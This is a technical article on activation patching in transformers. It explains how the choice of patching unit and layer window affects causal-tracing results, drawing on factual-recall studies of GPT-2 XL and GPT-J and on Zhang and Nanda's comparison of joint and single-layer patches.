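# Patching granularity and window size when localizing computation in transformers

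## What activation patching replaces, and the units it can use

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, and researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Some researchers call it interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

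Ablation, an older way to test a component, sets its activations to zero or to an average. Patching is more selective, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component hurts the answer if the component matters for anything in that prompt, including that it is in English. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

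A patching unit is the set of activations that one intervention replaces together, and its size is the granularity of the experiment. A unit can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one direction inside one vector. The choice of unit affects which parts of a model look important, and for some units the transformer architecture determines the result, regardless of what the model has learned.

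### The grid of layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, draw the computation as a grid with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds a vector $h_i^{(l)}$, the residual state at position $i$ after layer $l$. A layer updates it by addition:

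$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between positions. It computes $a_i^{(l)}$ from the previous layer's states at positions 1 to $i$, while the MLP works on each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's state at the last position.

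Since each layer adds to what is already there, the equation unrolls into a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes any state as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Each attention sublayer's output splits further into the contributions of heads that run in parallel. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes one head's contribution as its output multiplied by its slice of the layer's output matrix. From here on, a component output means the amount that one MLP, attention sublayer or head adds to the state.

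### Three runs, two effects, two measures

The standard experiment has three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates them with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the right continuation is "Paris". The experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run it receives "The Colosseum is in", and "Paris" loses to "Rome".
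3. In the patched run it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one unit with its saved value from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual from the altered value.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the unit carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Patching clean states into a corrupted run is called restoration. Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing, in which they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored clean states. With noise, the experimenter doesn't need to find a matching prompt, but Zhang and Nanda suspect that it puts the model into internal states that no real prompt would produce.

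The total effect is the change in output from replacing the whole input, and the indirect effect is the change from patching one unit. Meng and colleagues express both in the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\text{total} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect} = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Zhang and Nanda recommend another measure, the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, and the logit difference $LD$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". They normalize it:

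$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The result is the indirect effect as a share of the total effect, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1. One argument for using this measure instead of probability is that a probability cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already pushed the probability of "Paris" close to zero, a component that works against "Paris" can barely lower it further. The subtraction also cancels the effect of any component that raises the scores of all cities equally.

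The choice of measure also matters when comparing units of different sizes, because a joint patch can raise probability by more than the sum of its parts' separate gains even when their effects on the logit difference add. Suppose a model divides all its probability between "Paris" and "Rome", with a logit difference of −4 in the corrupted run. Two patches each raise the logit difference by 2, and together they raise it by 4. Either patch alone raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.12, a gain of 0.10. Both together raise it to 0.50, a gain of 0.48, which is more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

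Parts often interact, and restoring one small unit may then have no effect even though it is part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which component C becomes active only if A and B are both active. Restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted, so the answer stays wrong, and only restoring C has an effect. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run, however, breaks the answer at any of the three components. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either one fixes the answer, but corrupting either one alone does nothing because the other still supplies the signal.

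### The units, from coarse to fine

Setting the granularity means choosing how many layers and positions to patch and how much of each vector to replace. The usual combinations follow, roughly from largest to smallest.

| Unit | What the experimenter overwrites | What stays corrupted, or recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| All positions of a layer | The residual state at every token after layer $l$ | Only the layers above $l$ recompute |
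| Layer window | States or component outputs in several adjacent layers, in one run | All other layers, and positions outside the unit |
| One residual state | $h_i^{(l)}$ at one position and layer | All other positions at that layer |
| One sublayer output | $a_i^{(l)}$ or $m_i^{(l)}$ | The rest of the sum at that position |
| One attention head | One head's share of $a_i^{(l)}$ | The other heads, the MLP and the rest of the sum |
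| Subspace of a state | The part of $h_i^{(l)}$ along chosen directions | The remainder of the same vector |

The order is loose because a unit can cover few components but many positions. For example, an experimenter can replace a single head's output at every position at once.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values off bar charts, defines a window of width $w$ as the layers $s$ to $s+w-1$ and replaces all the chosen states in them in a single pass through the model. The result is a single measurement of the joint effect, not a sum or average of single-layer effects. The study plots this result at the window's centre, $s + (w-1)/2$. It interprets a larger effect from a wider window as accumulated recovery, which does not necessarily mean that every layer in the window performs the same operation. A window can also extend through the last layer.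 *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) patches layer $l$ and every layer after it so that later layers cannot suppress the restored signal.

Patching a single head requires care about where to intervene. Attention at a position compares a query vector with the key vectors of earlier positions and copies in the value vectors where they match. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so patching those alters more than one head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by overwriting each head's output just before the projection that writes it into the residual state.

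For a subspace patch, the experimenter picks a few perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $Q$, and moves the state only along those:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + QQ^{\top}\left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

Patching along a set of directions becomes whole-state patching, which replaces the entire vector, when the directions span the whole space. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching one neuron is also a special case, because the direction is then a single coordinate axis. Experimenters often learn the directions by training, which adds complications. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with residual states and moving to smaller units only after those have narrowed the search.

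### A running total and an increment

A residual state and a component output are different objects, though both are vectors of the same length taken from nearly the same spot in the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) lists five vectors that can be patched at each layer and position. Three are states, taken before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. The other two are increments, the attention output and the MLP output.

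The state after layer 20 is the sum of the embedding and everything that twenty layers have added at that position, so overwriting it with the clean state replaces every term in the sum. Overwriting only the MLP output of layer 20 changes the state by $m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$ and leaves the other terms corrupted. A large effect from overwriting the state is therefore no evidence that layer 20 contributed to it, because the decisive addition may have come at layer 5.

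Patching residual states and patching attention outputs can give different results. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) patched residual states in Llama-3.1-8B to find where the model settles whether to answer from its prompt or from what it learned in training. The patch worked after layer 16, but it took patching attention outputs to show that the attention sublayers of layers 13 to 16 had moved the information in. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a particular word, copying one position's activations from a baseline run into the run with the ban. Where the model had obeyed, replacing the residual state at layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, while replacing an attention output changed it by at most 0.10.

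The curves for accumulated state and for individual layers can also differ in shape. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from damaged inputs. In its ten-layer model, the effect of the accumulated state at undamaged positions grew steadily from layer 0 to layer 4, but each layer's attention added about the same amount. Someone who saw only the state curve might conclude that the later layers did more of the repair.

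An increment also reflects the work of earlier components, since the clean run computed it from clean inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output is not, even though the circuit cannot work without the head. This is because the saved neuron value already depends on both a clean head and a clean embedding.

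Software can also return a different vector from the one a researcher expects. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that in the GPT-NeoX family the standard list of hidden states ends with a vector taken after the final normalization, not the last layer's residual state. In Mamba, which is not a transformer, each block returns its output separately from a running total that does not yet include it. A researcher who uses that total as the state after the block is one block early and gets no error message. The resulting relative error is 0.31 in the middle of the stack and over 0.90 at either end.

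### Why a whole layer always gives the total effect

Suppose an experimenter overwrites the residual state after layer 10, at every position, with the state from the clean run. The later layers depend only on those states and on inputs that are the same in both runs, such as position indices, so they repeat the clean run's computation exactly. The patched output is therefore the clean output, and the indirect effect equals the total effect.

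Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a whole layer a complete cut, because every path from the input to the answer passes through it. They prove that patching a complete cut gives exactly the total effect for every pair of prompts. The proof assumes that the prompts have equal length, aligned positions and the same padding, and that each layer reads only from the layer directly below. After the last layer, the last position alone is a complete cut, because the prediction depends only on it. Since whole-layer patching gives 100% of the total effect at every layer, it can confirm that the patching code works but cannot distinguish one layer from another.

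Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched residual states at a single position for this reason, but they replaced attention and MLP outputs at all positions of a layer. Those results are informative because the corrupted running total bypasses the replaced output and still reaches the layers above.

A similar identity holds when a set of positions is patched at every layer. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models a list of example sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and made a second prompt with the two labels exchanged. They replaced the keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, with those from the second prompt. In Qwen3-4B this shifted the log-probability margin between the answers by −7.18 nats (natural-log units), exactly as much as exchanging the labels in the prompt. The match is guaranteed because all other positions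 start with identical embeddings in both prompts, and if they agree going into one layer, they read the same keys and values there and agree going into the next. As a reviewer pointed out to Gao and Gao, this argument also works for a randomly initialized transformer. Only restricted patches gave information about the model. In SmolLM3-3B, patching the label tokens' keys and values only in layers 21 to 29 produced −2.94 nats of the full −5.55 nat shift.

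When a patch leaves out some positions of a layer, the answer can still depend on what those positions hold, so the patch's effect need not equal the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this a partial cut. In their running example, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. A partial cut can also exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, restoring the adjective and verb positions together gave 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so a mixture of clean and corrupted states moved the output further than the clean prompt did. Pythia-410m was the only one of the seven models compared that went above 100%.

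Partial cuts do distinguish layers, because the information moves between positions as depth increases. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped names in a prompt and restored clean states for one kind of token at a time. Restoring the name tokens recovered 0.93 of the margin at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and nothing by layer 24. Restoring a set of marker tokens recovered less than 0.05 before layer 13 and passed 0.5 at layer 16. Restoring names, markers and descriptions together recovered at least 0.86 at every layer, close to the flat line of a complete cut.

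Patching one position at a time can also miss how information moves between positions. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), the state at a word naming a shape determined the answer up to about layer 20, and the state at a later colon determined it from layer 23. Patching any single token between them left the answer unchanged at every layer. The study concluded that several tokens together carry the information between these two positions, and it patched them jointly to find the heads responsible.

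### What a window of states leaves behind

When an experimenter patches the residual states at one position across a window of layers, only the last patch determines the state that leaves the window at that position. If the window covers layers 10 to 14 at position $i$, the experimenter sets the state after layer 10 to its clean value, and layer 11 computes a new state from it. The experimenter then overwrites that new state with the clean state after layer 11, and so on up to layer 14. At position $i$, layer 15 therefore receives the clean state after layer 14, just as it would if the experimenter had patched layer 14 alone.

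The patches at layers 10 to 13 can affect the answer only through other positions. Later tokens that attend to position $i$ in layers 11 to 14 get clean states from it because of the window. If $i$ is the last token of the prompt, there are no later tokens, and the five-layer window gives exactly the same result as a single patch at layer 14. The results also match if the unit includes every position, since the last patch then overwrites everything. In both cases, the result appears at layer 12 when plotted at the window's centre.

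*Deneb-Vritra* shows why the last layer patched in a window matters. Clean marker states inserted before layer 13 had no lasting effect, because the markers attend to the names again in layers 13 to 16 and take in the corrupted names. A window on the markers that ended at layer 12 would have the same problem, however early it began. One that ended at layer 16 would deliver the clean marker state, as a single patch at layer 16 does.

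Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, built a method around these side routes. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the state at the name after one layer into all later layers at that position. If the model still answered "German", the name needed no further processing after that layer. They then looked for earlier layers they could skip. They passed the output of each kept layer directly to the next kept layer and filled the skipped layers with states from a prompt about Bill Gates. Those states never reach the next kept layer at the name's position, but later tokens can still attend to them. The model therefore still answers "German" only if the later tokens do not depend on Merkel's states in the skipped layers. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the necessary layers were often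 not adjacent, and most facts had at least one alternative set of layers that also sufficed.

In a window of component outputs, by contrast, no patch overwrites another. Replacing the MLP outputs of layers 10 to 14 adds five clean outputs to the residual stream, which still contains the corrupted embedding, the attention outputs, and the MLP outputs from outside the window. Each additional layer can therefore add to the effect at the patched position itself, as in the ten-layer windows of MLP outputs that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing.

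## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL with ten-layer windows

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, recalls facts. They restored residual states one at a time, but restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers. Many later studies of factual recall adopted such windows along with the method.

### The experiment and its results by unit

Meng and colleagues first collected facts the model could recall. They gave it statements from CounterFact, a dataset they compiled, and had it continue each text with its most probable tokens. If it produced the right answer before any other capitalized word, they kept the text before the answer as a prompt. In a random sample of 1,000 such prompts, the model gave the right token an average probability of 27.0%.

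They then added Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and repeated each run with ten noise samples. The average probability of the right token fell to 8.47%. They report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Next they restored one unit per run, at every layer and token position, and averaged the indirect effects over all prompts. Two places in the grid had large effects. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which was no surprise, since the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues called this a new discovery. The effects there depended on the unit:

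| Unit restored at the last subject token | Largest average effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| One residual state | 8.7 points, at layer 15 | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | 6.6 points, around layer 17 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | 1.6 points | 9% |

Attention had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt, where a window around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs are decisive at the subject, while attention matters more at the end of the prompt.

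One number in the paper's appendix does not fit the table. The appendix gives 15.0% as the average probability after restoring a single state at around layer 15, which is only 6.5 points above the corrupted 8.47%. The main text reports a gain of 8.7 points, which would require about 17.2%, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the best MLP window, which does fit the main text's 6.6 points, so perhaps the MLP value was entered in both places by mistake. The discrepancy affects the comparison between the first two rows, but not the one between MLPs and attention. If the single-state gain is 8.7 points, restoring one state has about a third more effect than restoring ten MLP outputs; if it is 6.5 points, the two effects are about equal.

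Meng and colleagues also checked whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last token with added noise. When they added noise to the following token as well, the effects became somewhat weaker but remained concentrated at the last subject token. Two other kinds of noise also produced measurable but smaller effects.

### Why the windows cover ten layers

In their appendix, Meng and colleagues report that restoring MLP or attention outputs one layer at a time had "generally negligible effects". They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. For a centre layer $l$, counting from 0, the window runs from $l-4$ to $l+5$, and the heatmap shows its effect at $l$. The MLP peak at layer 17 is therefore the joint effect of restoring the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 22.

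Each cell in the published heatmap for states represents one vector, while each cell in the MLP and attention heatmaps represents a ten-layer window of up to ten vectors. MLPs and attention can be compared fairly in this respect because both use the same window. Comparing either with the states is harder, because the number of vectors differs and each state accumulates the outputs of earlier layers.

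Windows also smooth the heatmap, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers and so tend to give similar values. Layer 17, for example, is in every window centred from 12 to 21, so the heatmap would show a band ten layers wide even if that layer alone produced the whole effect. Windows are shorter at the ends of the model, with six layers at centre 0 and five at centre 47, which tends to lower the effects there.

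The weak results for single outputs have several possible explanations. If ten MLPs shared the 6.6 points equally and their effects simply added, each would account for 0.66 points, which would look negligible beside peaks of 6 to 9 points. The layers may instead depend on one another, so that a clean output from one has little effect until the others are clean too. Measuring in probability may also exaggerate the joint effect. Comparing the sum of the single-layer effects with the joint effect would separate simple addition from the other two explanations. Meng and colleagues give no numbers for single layers, but Zhang and Nanda later patched them one at a time.

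Individual prompts often gave stronger results than the averages suggest. When Meng and colleagues chose the best MLP window for each prompt and then averaged, the probability reached 23.6%, fairly close to the clean 27.0%. Choosing the best single state at the last subject token for each prompt gave 19.5%. Both figures exceed the average at any fixed layer because the best layer varies between prompts, and because taking a maximum favors noise that raises the score. MLP windows score higher than single states here, the reverse of the table. This may be because the search for the best MLP window covered every token position.

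### Freezing the MLPs

Meng and colleagues tested the MLPs in a second way, without ten-layer windows. They restored a single state at the last subject token, as before, but prevented the MLPs at that position from responding to it. For a state at layer $l$ and position $i$, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the MLP outputs at position $i$.
2. Run it again and restore the clean state $h_i^{(l)}$.
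3. In every later layer, hold the MLP output at position $i$ at its saved corrupted value.
4. Compare the effect on the answer with that of ordinary restoration.

The effect with frozen, or severed, MLPs is

$$P\left(\text{answer} \mid h_i^{(l)} \text{ clean},\; m_i^{(k)} \text{ corrupted for all } k > l\right) - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If freezing the later MLPs removes a state's effect, the effect depended on what those MLPs computed from that state. Freezing them removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but made little difference for states in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs at the same position produced no such transition. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers perform an essential step in recalling a fact.

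The number of frozen MLPs falls as $l$ rises, so the curves with and without freezing have to meet by the last layer. The result is informative because the change comes at around layer 18, when almost thirty MLPs above it are still frozen. The test freezes all of these MLPs together, so it can show that the MLPs above a given layer matter jointly, but it does not measure the contribution of any one of them.

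The test is less sensitive to attention. Restoring one state leaves the earlier subject tokens corrupted, so attention at the last subject token reads corrupted states from them whether or not it is frozen. Freezing attention can only block changes that come from the restored state, which influences how much the last subject token attends to each position and what it copies from itself. If attention at this position mainly collects information from the earlier parts of a name, the test will mostly miss that contribution.

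Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis based on the two experiments. Under this hypothesis, middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the subject at its last token and produce facts about it. Their outputs add up in the residual state, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt.

They also proposed that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact, citing earlier evidence that reordering transformer layers changes behaviour little. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes the weights of only one MLP, even though their tracing needed ten layers to produce a clear effect. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18, which they describe as the centre of the MLP effect. Researchers later disputed whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit.

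### Prompts where another token is decisive

The last token of the subject has a large effect on average, but Meng and colleagues show several prompts that depend on a different token. In two of their examples, the model has to name the company that made a Microsoft product. For the file system NTFS, the MLP outputs at the last letter are decisive, as the hypothesis predicts. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media".

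When the prompt is about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the model's answer depends mainly on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". When the prompt is about where Madame de Montesson died, the answer depends mainly on "Madame". In one of these two prompts, restoring a state at the last subject token lowered the probability of the answer. In another prompt, no run of MLP outputs inside the name was decisive, and the model's prediction that the person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing".

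The average heatmap groups tokens by their role in the prompt, so these cases appear only as weaker effects at the last subject token. Patching all the subject's tokens as one unit would include the decisive word in the Windows, Mitsubishi and Madame examples, but could not show which word it was.

### How the windows spread to other models and methods

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the traces on 501 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They again restored single states in some traces and ten layers of MLP or attention outputs in others. Ten layers make up 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of GPT-J, so the same window gave a coarser view of GPT-J.

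"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" selects layers for its editing method, MEMIT, by comparing ordinary restoration with restoration while the MLPs are frozen, instead of using the peak from windowed restoration. The gap between the two is large in the early layers and shrinks after layer 8, so MEMIT spreads each edit over the MLPs of layers 3 to 8.

The two tests gave different results for attention in GPT-J. Attention outputs in the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, unlike in GPT-2 XL, but freezing attention did not shift the curve. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that early attention probably assembles the tokens of the subject's name and plays no important part in recalling facts about the subject.

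In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the same disagreement in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that freezing had failed to suppress attention properly. They instead zeroed attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. By this measure, early attention contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models.

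The weakness of the freezing test could explain the disagreement. Early attention can bring in information from other tokens, which freezing leaves in place but setting the attention output to zero removes. However, the score could drop because the model lost a stored fact or merely because it lost the rest of the name. The result of Choe and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that early attention is necessary for recalling facts than that attention stores them.

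Windows also became common in studies that block attention. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) prevented the last token of a prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens, using windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

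Geva and colleagues blocked attention across windows of layers because, if they blocked it in only one layer, the same information could pass between the two positions in another. They tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows caused larger drops, and the order of the two stages stayed the same, except that blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers.

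A weak single-layer effect means something different in blocking than in restoration, because the other layers may deliver the same information when one layer is blocked.

Geva and colleagues also set MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL. They then read the most probable words from the subject's state at layer 40 and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early MLP outputs reduced that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This supports a large role for early MLPs, though the result again applies to ten layers jointly. In this experiment, they labelled each window by its first layer, whereas Meng and colleagues used the centre, so the same ten layers would appear four layers later in Meng and colleagues' heatmaps.

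Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, scaled the windows to each model's depth, using about 12% of the layers. Their reason was similar to that of Meng and colleagues: sublayers contribute gradually, and their sum produces the effect. They found an early MLP effect at the subject in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM. They based these findings mainly on logits because probability exaggerated the importance of some tokens.

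The window sizes varied considerably between these studies:

| Study | Model and number of layers | Intervention | Window | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 | Restore MLP or attention outputs | 10 | 21% |
| Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 | Restore MLP or attention outputs | 10 | 36% |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 | Block attention | 9 | 19% |
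| Geva and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 | Block attention | 5 | 18% |
| Fierro and colleagues | mT5, 24; XGLM, 32; EuroLLM, 42 | Restore sublayer outputs | 3; 4; 5 | About 12% |
| Fierro and colleagues | mT5, 24; XGLM, 32; EuroLLM, 42 | Block attention | 4; 6; 7 | About 18% |
| Choe and colleagues | Four main models, 16 to 48 | Set MLP or attention outputs to zero | 5 | 10% to 31% |

Teaching materials also use this convention. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduced the original heatmaps in a tutorial for pyvene, a library for intervening on models. The tutorial's code restores hidden states one layer at a time, and MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time. Its windows run from five layers before the centre to four after, one layer earlier than windows with the same centre in the appendix by Meng and colleagues. The joint effect of layers 13 to 22 therefore appears at layer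 18 in the tutorial's plots and at layer 17 under the appendix's definition. Course slides from the University of Toronto link to this tutorial and instruct students to use windows for MLP and attention layers but to patch entire layers individually.

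## The same factual recall patched one layer at a time

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda measured the single-layer effects that Meng and colleagues had called negligible in GPT-2 XL, and summed them over each window. Restoring all the layers in a window together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. Patching one layer at a time therefore misses part of the effect of patching the whole window.

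### Joint patches and summed single layers

The experiments used PairedFacts, a set of 145 prompt pairs that Zhang and Nanda selected from the data of Meng and colleagues. The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, as in "Wii MotionPlus is developed by" and "Chromebook Pixel is developed by". GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% on the original sample.

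For the main comparison, Zhang and Nanda kept the original conditions: noise on the subject's embeddings, and probability as the measure. They then did the following at the last subject token:

1. Restore the MLP output of one layer, record the gain in probability, and repeat this for every layer.
2. For each window, add up the separate gains of its layers. With a window of five, the value plotted at layer 4 is the sum of the gains for layers 2 to 6.
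3. Restore all the MLP outputs of the window in a single run and record the joint gain.
4. Divide the highest joint gain by the highest summed gain.

If $E_l$ is the effect of restoring layer $l$ alone and $J_W$ is the effect of restoring window $W$ jointly, the ratio is

$$\frac{\max_W J_W}{\max_W \sum_{l \in W} E_l}$$

Both maxima are over the middle layers only. The first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output regardless of the task, so the effects in the first three layers are large for reasons unrelated to factual recall.

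A running sum smooths a curve as a sliding window does, and it also grows as the window widens. So neither smoothing nor the larger number of layers can explain why the joint peak is higher than the peak of the running sum.

| Window width | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Summed peak as a share of joint peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 | 71% |
| 5 layers | 1.75 | 57% |
| 10 layers | 1.59 | 63% |

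The ratio is highest for five-layer windows and lower for ten-layer windows. Zhang and Nanda write that wider windows produce a more pronounced concentration, but they do not discuss this drop in the ratio. It may occur because a ten-layer window includes more distant layers whose effects simply add. Such layers raise the joint gain and the summed gain by the same amount, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

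The joint gain and the summed gain can also peak at different windows. At the window where the joint gain peaks, the summed gain is no higher than its own peak, so the ratio there is at least the table's figure.

Patching a window of layers jointly typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than summing the effects of patching the layers one at a time. This held across the combinations of window width, measure and corruption method, not just for noise and probability. The comparison covers only GPT-2 XL.

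Patching single layers gave little sign of where factual recall happens. Across all the measures and both corruption methods, the middle layers showed a weak peak or none. For example, corrupting with noise and measuring probability gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

The summed effects of the single layers thus account for more than half of the window's joint peak, but not for the remaining 29% to 43%. If the ratio of 1.59 also held for the original prompts, about 4.2 of the peak's 6.6 percentage points would come from the ten single layers, or about 0.4 points each, and the other 2.4 points would appear only when the layers are clean together. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of prompts differ.

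### Noise raises the peak for a different reason

Zhang and Nanda report a second, larger ratio. Across window widths, adding noise to the subject gave a peak two to five times as high as replacing it with the subject from the paired prompt. This ratio is easy to confuse with the one from the comparison with summed layers, but it comes from changing only the corruption, not the way of patching.

When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five layers, the peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly visible with token replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. There are therefore two separate reasons to doubt the original peak. Noise could overstate the effect relative to real prompts even in a single-layer experiment, and using windows could still overstate it with real prompts.

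Zhang and Nanda have doubts about noise, so they recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs exist. However, they do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and noise does not always give the sharper peak. When they patched single MLP outputs at the last token of arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, token replacement produced up to four times the concentration that noise did for addition and subtraction, while the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

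They use the word "inflated" only for windows, and they offer two possible explanations, both of which they call speculation:

- **Blocked corrupted information.** If only the MLP output of layer 15 is clean, the MLPs of layers 16 and above still read a largely corrupted state and add corrupted outputs to it. A window replaces those outputs too.
- **Joint computation.** Several layers may together perform a step that none of them can perform alone, such as a large increase in the logit of the right answer.

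Two small illustrative calculations help test these explanations. They use invented gains, not measurements of GPT-2 XL. The first calculates how much excess can arise without any interaction between layers, and the second tests whether blocking corrupted information is enough to produce an excess.

### Illustration 1: ten equal steps in log odds

As in the earlier example with "Paris" and "Rome", independent patches can raise the probability more when applied together than the sum of their separate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that plots of probability are too sharp for this reason. The same calculation for a window of layers gives a ratio to compare with the measured ratios.

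Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 8.47%, as in the original experiment, so the log odds, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, are −2.38. Suppose also that each restored MLP output adds 0.1 to the log odds, whatever the other layers do. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 9.28%, a gain of 0.81 points. Restoring ten layers together adds 1.0 to the log odds and raises the probability to 20.1%, a gain of 11.6 points, whereas the ten gains measured one layer at a time sum to 8.1 points.

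| Layers restored | Joint gain | Sum of single gains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 points | 2.4 points | 1.09 |
| 5 | 4.8 points | 4.0 points | 1.18 |
| 10 | 11.6 points | 8.1 points | 1.44 |

The layers in this example don't depend on one another, so the excess comes entirely from measuring the effect in probability. The curve from log odds to probability gets steeper as the probability approaches 50% and flattens above 50%, where the effect reverses. Starting from 50%, patching the same ten layers together raises the probability by 23.1 points, while the gains from patching them one at a time add up to 25.0 points.

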